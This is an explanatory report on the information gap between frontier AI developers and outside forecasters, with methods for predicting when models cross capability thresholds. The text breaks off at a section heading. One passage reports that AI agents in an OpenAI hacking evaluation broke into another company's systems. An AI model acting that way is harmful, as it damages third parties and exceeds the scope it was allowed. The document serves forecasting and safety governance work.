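# What AI developers know about a model in training that outside forecasters do not, and how much each missing input matters

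## What a developer knows that an outside analyst does not

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Two examples from 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Regulators, rival companies and independent forecasters want to know what the next model will be able to do before it arrives, particularly in biology, hacking and AI research, where more capable models can be more dangerous and safeguards take time to prepare.

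The company training the model also makes such forecasts, with much more information. Its staff chose the training data and network design, and they can monitor the training and test the unfinished model. An outside analyst, meaning anyone who makes forecasts about a model without the developer's internal data, must estimate these things from published results, remarks on earnings calls and the record of earlier models.

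### The stages of training and the records they leave

Developers begin with trial runs, in which they train a series of small models with the same recipe and fit a formula to the results. This formula, called a *scaling law*, predicts a model's error or test scores from its size, the amount of data or the *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The developer then has the recipe, the fitted curve and a list of ideas that failed. Outsiders normally see none of this at the time. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recall that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. Those laws describe how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data, which directly affects how good a model a developer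 can train with that budget.

The developer then decides on the architecture (the design of the network, including its number of adjustable parameters) and the *data mixture* (which sources the model trains on and in what proportions). The developer knows both exactly, while the public gets only a brief description at release. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's launch, has one sentence on the data, about "diverse datasets" and filtering. Anthropic described the data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, as a proprietary mix of public internet material, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. According to *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of that launch, Anthropic disclosed neither the parameter count nor the architecture. Published quantities can be very coarse.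 The form on which Google summarised the training data of its Gemma 4 models has three boxes for video: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours (a hundredfold range), and more than 1 million hours.

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training the full-sized model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. The *pretraining loss* is its average error at this task on text that the developer held back from training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08, and at one in six the loss falls to about 1.79. The developer's staff can check the loss throughout the run. Outsiders rarely see it for a frontier model,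 although OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published some loss figures.

What the public hears during pretraining is usually closer to what Google said about Gemini 4 in July 2026. According to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), the company described its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the next generation needed much larger base models and that internal progress was exciting. Pichai did not give the model's size or its loss. The date of the announcement misled at least one forecaster. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* treated that date, 21 July, as the start of pretraining, although an announcement that a run is under way shows only that it has begun by then. The forecast put the median date for general availability at 15 June 2027, with a one-in-ten chance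 of release before 15 March. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October 2026, twelve weeks after the announcement and, as FutureSearch (2026) acknowledged when grading its forecast, five months before the 10th percentile. 9to5Google guessed November or December from the dates of past releases and came much closer.

During training, the developer saves *checkpoints*, copies of the partly trained model that staff can test much as they would a finished one. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff examine checkpoints at the end of a post-training run to see whether the model has gained meaningful abilities since its last full assessment. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Outsiders do not normally see the test results as they come in. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, for example, the card for Gemini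 4 Argon is dated 13 October, the day the model became generally available.

*Post-training* is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. It is mainly fine-tuning, in which the model learns from chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The developer knows how much post-training it has planned, while outsiders learn of the plan when the company chooses to mention it. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It did so after AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted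 a large run on 28 August, but OpenAI did not disclose the run's size or the improvement it expected, both of which an analyst would want to know.

The results of the final evaluations depend heavily on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that in the first tests on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. An outside analyst has to infer how hard the testers tried, which the developer knows, from whatever description accompanies the published score.

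The developer's own staff may then use the model for weeks or months. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. They think competition has since shortened the delay. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview one month after starting to use it internally, even though the company had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities.

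Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a partial exception to this secrecy. Google DeepMind released both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of *Gemma 4 31B*, so an outsider with enough hardware can measure the loss directly or try a different post-training recipe. Developers of open-weight models still generally keep the data mixture secret.

### Capability thresholds

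A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability, for example in biology, hacking or AI research, at which a developer or government says that stronger safeguards are needed. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

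- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed over this line. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that view the night before, after a few days of evaluations. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the training data had contained the answers. Staff therefore built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript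 in the Chrome browser, and experts tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A reader of OpenAI's website could therefore learn that Astra might be at the Critical level less than a day after the company reached that view, and almost four weeks before release. But OpenAI chose to give that notice, and it did not include the scores behind it.

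Thresholds for AI research are harder to judge from outside. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. In the policy's example, ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, and the doubled rate would multiply it by about 81. Google can also judge its research thresholds partly by how much its own research has sped up. Much of this evidence exists only inside the company, so an outsider could remain unsure long after a model had crossed such a threshold.

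### Who the outsiders are

A public forecaster works from releases, system cards, benchmark scores and rumour. A rival company has all of these plus its own trial runs, which show what a similar recipe yields at a given scale. Buck and Anders, who hear a lot about one company from friends at another, say some companies also track gossip about their competitors fairly well.

Regulators see what the law requires developers to disclose. California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models in internal use. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on the companies' frameworks, so regulators have partly inherited the developers' categories. A regulator can learn from a quarterly risk report that a powerful model exists, but a loss curve or a series of checkpoint scores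 would be much more useful for forecasting the next one.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's staff, models and data, such as the nonprofit METR has had at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators come closer than any other outsiders to knowing what the developer knows, but even employees do not see everything, because companies restrict access to some projects. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee knows somewhat more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outside researcher does not.

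Foreign governments could fall almost anywhere on this scale. A government that relies on open sources is in the same position as a public forecaster, while one that had stolen the model's weights could run its own tests, possibly with more money and expertise than the developer's evaluators have. Barnett and Thiergart reported in 2024 that experts thought determined states could carry out such a theft.

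### Three kinds of ignorance

A developer knows the parameter count, data mixture, loss so far and post-training schedule of a model in training, and withholds them. Sharing these facts would immediately remove some of an outside analyst's uncertainty. Buck and Anders estimate that, for a well-connected safety researcher, joining a frontier company is worth about as much as a crystal ball that shows 2.5 months into the future. They add that secrets about algorithms and architecture have historically been the least important part of this inside information. Buck is openly unsure of the figure, although company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median. The figure also measures usefulness for safety work, not forecast error. And 2.5 months may not be short, since Gemini 4 went from the first public word of its pretraining to general availability in about that time.

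Even an analyst with access to every file would not learn some other facts, because the developer could measure them but has not. OpenAI did not know in early August whether Astra was Critical, and found out by building harder tests. The first testers recorded 5% for GPT-4 Turbo on those memory flaws, although it could already exploit most of them. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. The developer still has an advantage on these unmeasured facts, because only it and those it gives access can run new tests on an unreleased model.

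Before a reinforcement-learning run ends, even the developer does not know exactly what abilities the model will have. The developer can estimate them from scaling laws and trial runs, but the estimate may be wrong. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests of today's models can reliably predict specific abilities in later ones, because the expected warning signs may appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or not at all. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

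Developers and outsiders share this last uncertainty, so it isn't part of the gap between them, but it limits how much inside data can improve a forecast. If most of the error comes from things nobody can know yet, even complete files would help only a little. This is the strongest basis for the objection that developers are often surprised too. Buck and Anders mention two examples of surprise. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies. Those staff were outsiders to DeepSeek, so their surprise is, if anything, evidence that inside data matter. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it, which is better evidence for the objection, although they were partly surprised by the public's reaction, which no training record could have contained.

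## How to state the forecast and measure the cost of a missing input

Before estimating whether a model will cross a capability threshold, an outside analyst needs a question with a definite answer. The question has to name the model, the test, the elicitation allowed, the deadline and the score that counts as crossing the threshold. For the same model, changing any of the other four can change the answer.

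For example, if the question had been whether OpenAI would judge GPT-6 Astra to be Critical for hacking by the end of August 2026, the answer would have been no, because the judgment came one day later. The question would also have needed to specify which version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined the threshold. On 18 August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework. The question would have needed to specify the form of the model too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned for Astra to stop a flagged task when customers used it through the API. An outsider testing that version would have measured the safeguards along with the model's hacking ability.

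Elicitation can make an even larger difference. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, with a few simple tools and at most 50 messages per task. The best public setup using the same model solved 62%. The paper therefore gives two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with light elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation.

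A workable question might be: "Will the most capable model that Company X has released by 30 June 2027 solve at least 70% of a fixed set of unpublished hacking tasks when a named laboratory tests it with its safety refusals removed, allowing one attempt and 2 million tokens per task?" The question also needs a rule for what happens if the laboratory never gets access.

Even a precisely defined test may not measure the danger that people care about. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if any model that could do the dangerous thing would also pass. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists further reasons why a score can mislead: test questions leak into training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and rewording a question can change the result. An analyst should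 therefore estimate separately the chance that a model reaches the score and the chance that the score means what it appears to mean.

### A common unit for errors

If one analyst's forecast is off by 5 percentage points on a mathematics test and another's is off by 10 points on a hacking test, it isn't obvious whose error is larger. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts both tests on one scale. The research group Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to its *Overview*.

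Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. No model takes every test, and models soon outgrow the older ones. The method therefore estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using models that took several of the same tests as links. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

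Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating.

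Rearranging the curve converts a score p on one benchmark into an ECI of C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. A threshold score of 72% therefore corresponds to an ECI of about 150 on ARC-AGI and 157 on WeirdML. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 5 percentage points in the score shifts the estimated ECI by about 1 point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 on WeirdML.

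Index points also convert into time. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so one point equals about 26 days of progress and six points equal about five months.

A single number hides some differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall ability on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. For a hacking threshold, the Cyber ECI described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* may be a better scale because it includes cybersecurity benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

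### The chance of crossing

Suppose the analyst's central estimate of the model's ability is m, the threshold is T, and the standard deviation of the forecast is s, all in index points. The standard deviation measures uncertainty: if errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within s of the central estimate. The chance that the model crosses the threshold is then

P = 1 − Φ((T − m) / s)

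The fraction (T − m) / s is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below that point. If the threshold is four points above the central estimate and s = 6, the distance is 0.67 standard deviations and the chance of reaching the threshold is about 25%. Halving s doubles the distance to 1.33 and lowers the chance to about 9%.

| Threshold | Chance of crossing if s = 6 | Chance of crossing if s = 3 |
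|---|---|---|
| 4 points above m | 25% | 9% |
| Equal to m | 50% | 50% |
| 4 points below m | 75% | 91% |

A smaller s therefore lowers the estimated chance of crossing the threshold when the threshold is above the central estimate, and raises it when the threshold is below. The formula assumes a bell curve, but real forecasts have more large misses than a bell curve implies, so the formula probably understates the chance of crossing a threshold far above the central estimate.

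### What a missing input costs

The variance of a forecast is s², the square of its standard deviation. The cost of a missing input is the variance that learning it would remove, on average over the values it might turn out to have:

cost = s² without the input − s² with it

Variance is the convenient measure because the squares of independent errors add. If two errors are a and b, the square of their sum is a² + 2ab + b². When the errors are unrelated, ab is positive about as often as negative and averages to zero, which leaves a² + b². Errors of 3 and 4 points therefore combine to 5 points, not 7. If the errors tend to go the same way, as when an analyst who overrates a company's chips also overrates its data, 2ab is positive on average and the total error is larger.

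Because independent errors add as squares, the largest unknown has a disproportionate effect on s. If s = 6, removing an independent error of 2 points reduces s only to 5.7, while removing one of 5 points reduces it to 3.3. An analyst could therefore collect several minor facts about a model and hardly improve the forecast.

Learning an input also moves the central estimate, and the analyst can't know in advance which way. Suppose a developer's files would reduce s from 6 to 3. This would remove 36 − 9 = 27 units of variance, and the central estimate would typically move by the square root of 27, or about 5.2 points. If the threshold is four points above the original estimate, a move of 5.2 points up would raise the chance of crossing it from 25% to about 65%, and an equal move down would reduce it to about 0.1%. Averaged over everything the files might contain, the chance stays at 25%, because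 otherwise the analyst should have changed the forecast before opening them.

Some variance would remain even if the developer published everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra met the Critical threshold because it could attack "many well-protected systems" given "the right tools and access". Neither phrase corresponds to a number. Suppose that reasonable readings of such a threshold have a standard deviation of 4 points and the forecast of the model's ability has a standard deviation of 3, which gives a combined standard deviation of 5. Complete disclosure about the model would only reduce this to 4. If the central reading of the threshold were 4 points above the model's known ability, there would still be a 16% chance that the model met the threshold. The developer's staff face the same uncertainty because they must interpret the same words. A sharper definition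 or a named test with a passing score would remove it.

Measurement error also limits forecasts. Even after release, Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, or a standard deviation of about 2 points.

### The order in which the analyst learns things

How much a missing input matters depends on what the analyst already knows. Training compute matters largely because it affects how well the model learns to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures that directly. As an illustration, if the total variance is 36, learning the compute alone might reduce it by 9, learning the loss alone by 16, and learning both by 17. Learning the compute then reduces the variance by 9 for an analyst who knows neither, but by only 1 for an analyst who already knows the loss. Adding the two separate reductions would give 25, which overstates the combined reduction of 17.

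Two inputs can also be more useful together than separately. A loss figure means little unless the analyst knows which text the developer measured it on, and the name of the text is useless without the figure, but having both may improve the forecast a lot.

A ranking of missing inputs has to state what the analyst knows at the start. One common measure, the *Shapley value*, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. This divides the credit fairly, but an analyst deciding what to ask a developer for next needs to know how much each input would add to what they already know.

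### Random error and bias

The errors discussed so far are random, as likely to be too high as too low, so they partly cancel over many forecasts. A *bias* pushes every forecast in the same direction, so averaging over more models or forecasters does not remove it.

Hidden methods are an obvious source of bias. Ho and colleagues show that an analyst who extended the trend in frontier capabilities at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They chose that date as the worst case. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues also describe how the bias could go the other way, for example if growth in training compute slowed.

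The average squared error of a series of forecasts is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the earlier example, an analyst with s = 3 and a threshold four points above the central estimate reported a 9% chance of crossing. If that estimate was four points too low because the analyst didn't know about a secret method, the correct figure was 50%. An analyst with the same bias and s = 6 would have reported 25%, which is closer. Precise public data can therefore make an outsider who has missed something important more confident in a wrong forecast.

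Outside forecasters all lack the same information, so their agreement is poor evidence against this kind of bias. If past surprises have mostly gone one way, the analyst can shift m in that direction to allow for another surprise, and should widen s because the size of that surprise is unknown. Learning about the hidden method would correct the forecasts for every model that uses it.

### The ideal experiment

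A researcher could estimate how much a missing input matters by taking released models and reconstructing what the public knew before each release. For each model, the researcher would make one forecast from that information alone and a second, using the same method, with one extra input, such as the pretraining loss. The estimate would be the average squared error of the first set of forecasts minus that of the second. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Repeating the comparison with different starting information would show how much the estimate depends on the order in which inputs are added.

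Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for 92 open models in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. They trained a statistical method to predict scores on 12 benchmarks, first from the number of parameters and training tokens alone, and then with details of the architecture and data added. They tested each version on models left out of its training. The extra details reduced the average error by between 3% and 28%, depending on the benchmark. If the error distribution keeps the same shape, the error variance falls by between about 6% and 48%.

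On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, guessing the median score gave an average error of 12.3 percentage points. Adding the parameter and token counts reduced it to 4.0, and adding the further details reduced it to 3.5. The last step looks small partly because the predictions already used the model's exact size and token count, which outsiders rarely know for a frontier model. The study is also a limited guide to frontier models because Liu and colleagues included few models above 50 billion parameters and none that had gone through post-training. They also did not separate the models by date, so a prediction could draw on data from models newer than the one being predicted.

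Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then fitted six forecasting methods to the earlier groups and tested them on the next. For frontier models, the best method predicted a general ability score from the release date, then predicted the benchmark result from that score. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 when training compute replaced the date. None of the six methods used both, so the result doesn't show whether compute would help someone who already knows the date. The test also included few frontier models, so the difference in error could be partly chance.

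Neither study used a frontier developer's private records, such as its loss curves or checkpoint scores. A developer could supply this evidence by sealing two forecasts before each release, one from staff with full access and one from outsiders with public data, and publishing both afterwards. Learning much this way would take many releases. Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that forecasts based on capability tests had no track record yet, and that few generations of models may remain in which to build one before the models become dangerous.

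## The starting estimate from published results

An analyst with no inside information can make a first forecast by extending the trend in published scores. Epoch AI does this for its capabilities index (ECI) by fitting a straight line to the scores and release dates of every model that had the highest ECI in the world when it came out. The September 2026 version uses 13 such models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the line rises by 14 points a year. A separate line for the earlier, non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year.

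The analyst forecasts the best model's score at a later date by reading it off the line. For 12 November 2026, the forecast was 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch built the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around each line. A 90% interval covers about 3.3 standard deviations of a bell curve, so this interval's width of 9.6 points implies a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

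The method can work very well. In June 2025 the record was 147.5, and scores among the five reasoning models that had set records by then were rising by 14.4 points a year. Adding one year's progress gives a forecast of 161.9 for June 2026, and the actual record that month was 162.5.

### Choosing the slope

The analyst also has to choose how much history to include. In an earlier analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines and estimated from the data where they met. In the best fit, the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The 90% range for the later slope was 13 to 18 points a year, and that range alone adds a 5-point spread to a forecast one year ahead.

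A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, tested it on the following six months, then added another model and repeated this. On the ECI and two other measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. An analyst interested in a biology threshold therefore has less reason to trust the faster slope.

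The line also describes the best model in the world, which may not be the model being forecast. Between February 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic released nine models that each set a new company record. On Epoch's September scores, they averaged 3.4 points below the frontier line, ranging from 5.5 below to 0.5 above, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A forecast for Anthropic's next model should therefore start about three points below the line.

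### Error in the index itself

Part of the scatter around the line is measurement error. With data up to December 2025, Epoch put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a 90% interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. By September 2026 the estimate was 153.1 and the interval had narrowed to between 151.3 and 155.1, a standard deviation of 1.1. Scores are therefore least certain just after a release, when an analyst most wants to add the new model to the trend.

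Old scores also change, because Epoch AI refits all models and benchmarks together whenever new results arrive. ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but by September it was 162.5. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a new statistical method on 4 November. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page now lists that model at 152, up from 150 in September. An analyst who compares a forecast on the old scale with a result on the new one could be off by a point or two from the change in scale alone.

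The error grows when a model gets nearly every question right. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a deliberately simple model of FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In that model, a score of 50% determines an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4, because the curve relating score to ECI is almost flat there. The best AI models are the most likely to score that high, unless Epoch keeps adding harder tests.

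### Inferring abilities from many scores

A single index assumes that one underlying ability explains most test results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They took models' public benchmark scores and looked for the weighted combinations of benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the first combination alone explained about 80% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues kept the top three as measures of ability and used S-shaped curves to relate them to scores on other tasks. They also related these measures to training compute within each family of models that share a similar recipe.

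The analyst can use other people's models as trial runs instead of training any. Pimpale and colleagues tested the first combination by itself. They left out one benchmark, calculated each model's general ability from the remaining benchmarks, and predicted the missing score for models newer than those in the fit. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 14.6 when they used only the release date.

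But the lower error requires scores for the model being predicted. An outsider can use this method to estimate how a released model would do on a hacking test nobody has run, but not how an unreleased model would do. A developer can use it much earlier by running a few cheap tests on a checkpoint, while an outsider has to wait for a new model family's first public results. Pimpale and colleagues add that predictions based on compute within an existing family miss improvements in methods between families, so they would be too low for future models.

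Later work tries to estimate those differences between families directly. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, argue that Ruan and colleagues used too many separate coefficients, one for each pairing of a family and a benchmark, and that this led to weak predictions. Their own method gives each family a hidden, or *latent*, term for every skill, which represents how efficiently its recipe turns size and data into ability:

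skill = family term + effect of model size and training tokens

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w × skill + b)))

Here g is the score from pure guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. The weight w sets how much the benchmark depends on the skill, and b sets how easy the benchmark is. With several skills, the method adds their weighted contributions. Cai and colleagues choose some benchmarks that each measure only one skill, so that the skills stay interpretable.

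When fitted to hundreds of open models on 12 benchmarks, separate patterns for each skill described the results better than one overall law. An outside forecaster would have the most trouble estimating the family term, which accounts for differences between model families. If the next model is built much like its predecessors, their scores help to estimate the term. If the developer has changed the architecture or the data, the forecaster knows only how much families usually differ. The forecaster would also have to guess the model's size and token count.

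*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, applies the same idea to the ECI, replacing its single score with scores for four skills. The reason was that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking can fit both results. A separate cyber or biology score would be closer to what most capability thresholds describe, but it would be noisier because fewer tests would go into it.

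### Forecasting agents in two steps

Pimpale and colleagues developed a method to forecast the benchmark scores of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, before anyone had tested them. The method predicts a model's general ability from its release date, then its benchmark score from that ability. For the first step, they fitted a straight line to frontier models only. For the second, they fitted an S-shaped curve to every model with both an ability measurement and a benchmark score, which let them use far more models than if they had fitted frontier scores directly to release dates.

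In Pimpale and colleagues' tests on past frontier models, predicting benchmark scores directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting the first combination of benchmark scores as an intermediate step cut this to 8.2, and using Elo ratings as the intermediate step gave 9.5. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. They used Elo for their actual forecasts because nearly every frontier model had a rating. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts made a year ahead.

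They published the forecasts in February 2025. The table compares them with the best scores that Epoch AI recorded for the end of that year in its review of a separate forecasting survey. It also shows the survey's median answers. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | Pimpale, light elicitation | Pimpale, strong elicitation | Survey median | Result |
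|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The results are best-known scores, so the fairer comparison is with the forecasts that assume strong elicitation. On that basis, the software forecast was 6 points too high and the hacking forecast 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast was also far too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, and a model passed it at least a year before the central date. This was probably because, as they had warned, almost all their data came from models trained before reasoning models appeared, and METR, which supplied the RE-Bench scores, had put little effort into elicitation.

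The Cybench error in index points depends on the benchmark's slope. If that slope lies between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the gap between 66% and 82% corresponds to 4 to 11 points.

### The record of human forecasters

AI Digest's survey had 421 participants. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably more optimistic about AI progress than most people, but still underestimated it on some benchmarks. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exactly right, at 40% against a result of 40.7%.

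The participants made their largest error on Cybench. Based on the written explanations, Epoch thinks some of them reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending its existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract. Outsiders have to predict what a company will disclose, and here doing so made the forecast worse.

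The survey also asked about capability thresholds, which are closer to the problem here. Participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas during 2025. The median estimate was 60% for a rise from low to medium in hacking, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three increases happened. The median estimates have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the weapons question shows how a forecaster can be roughly right about benchmarks and wrong about a threshold. Many participants doubted that models would give meaningful help to people without expertise.

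Specialists have made similar errors. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with exceptional records on earlier questions). In a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out below the post that this part had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had together already solved three different problems. The Institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

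Forecasters did better when asked about the ECI itself. The median on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a small play-money prediction market, was about 172 in March 2026 and about 174 in April. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's scores. Traders in April came closer to that score than Epoch's trend line did with data from September.

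### Why the trend is slow to show a change

The weakness of extrapolation is clearest around September 2024, when o1-mini was released. On Epoch's September 2026 scores, the record before then was 130, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. At the earlier pace of 8.3 points a year, an analyst would have expected a record of about 140 by September 2025. The actual record was 150, so the forecast would have been too low by more than a year's progress at the old pace.

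An analyst could not have corrected the slope quickly. The new model scored 6.6 points above the old record, but one result cannot show whether progress has sped up or has jumped once and will continue at the old rate. More records would settle the question, but only o1 set another in the six months after o1-mini. Individual models also scatter around the line by about two points, which is as much as a slope steeper by 8 points a year would add in three months. Even with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI's 90% range for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also acknowledges that its method looks for a single sudden break, although a real acceleration could be gradual.

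Published data also omit unreleased models. When Epoch downloaded the scores for its current trend on 1 September 2026, the record holder was Claude Fable 5, which was almost three months old. OpenAI had been evaluating GPT-6 Astra for weeks and concluded that same day that it was Critical for hacking. Outside analysts therefore lacked data on the most informative model for estimating the new pace, while OpenAI's staff could include it in their forecasts.

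Analysts now face the same problem with Claude Fable 5.2, which was six points above the line. If the record returns to the old trend, it should be about 182 in November 2027. If the lead persists and the pace stays at 14 points a year, it should be 188. Extending the pace between June and November 2026 gives about 201.

### How wide the forecast should be

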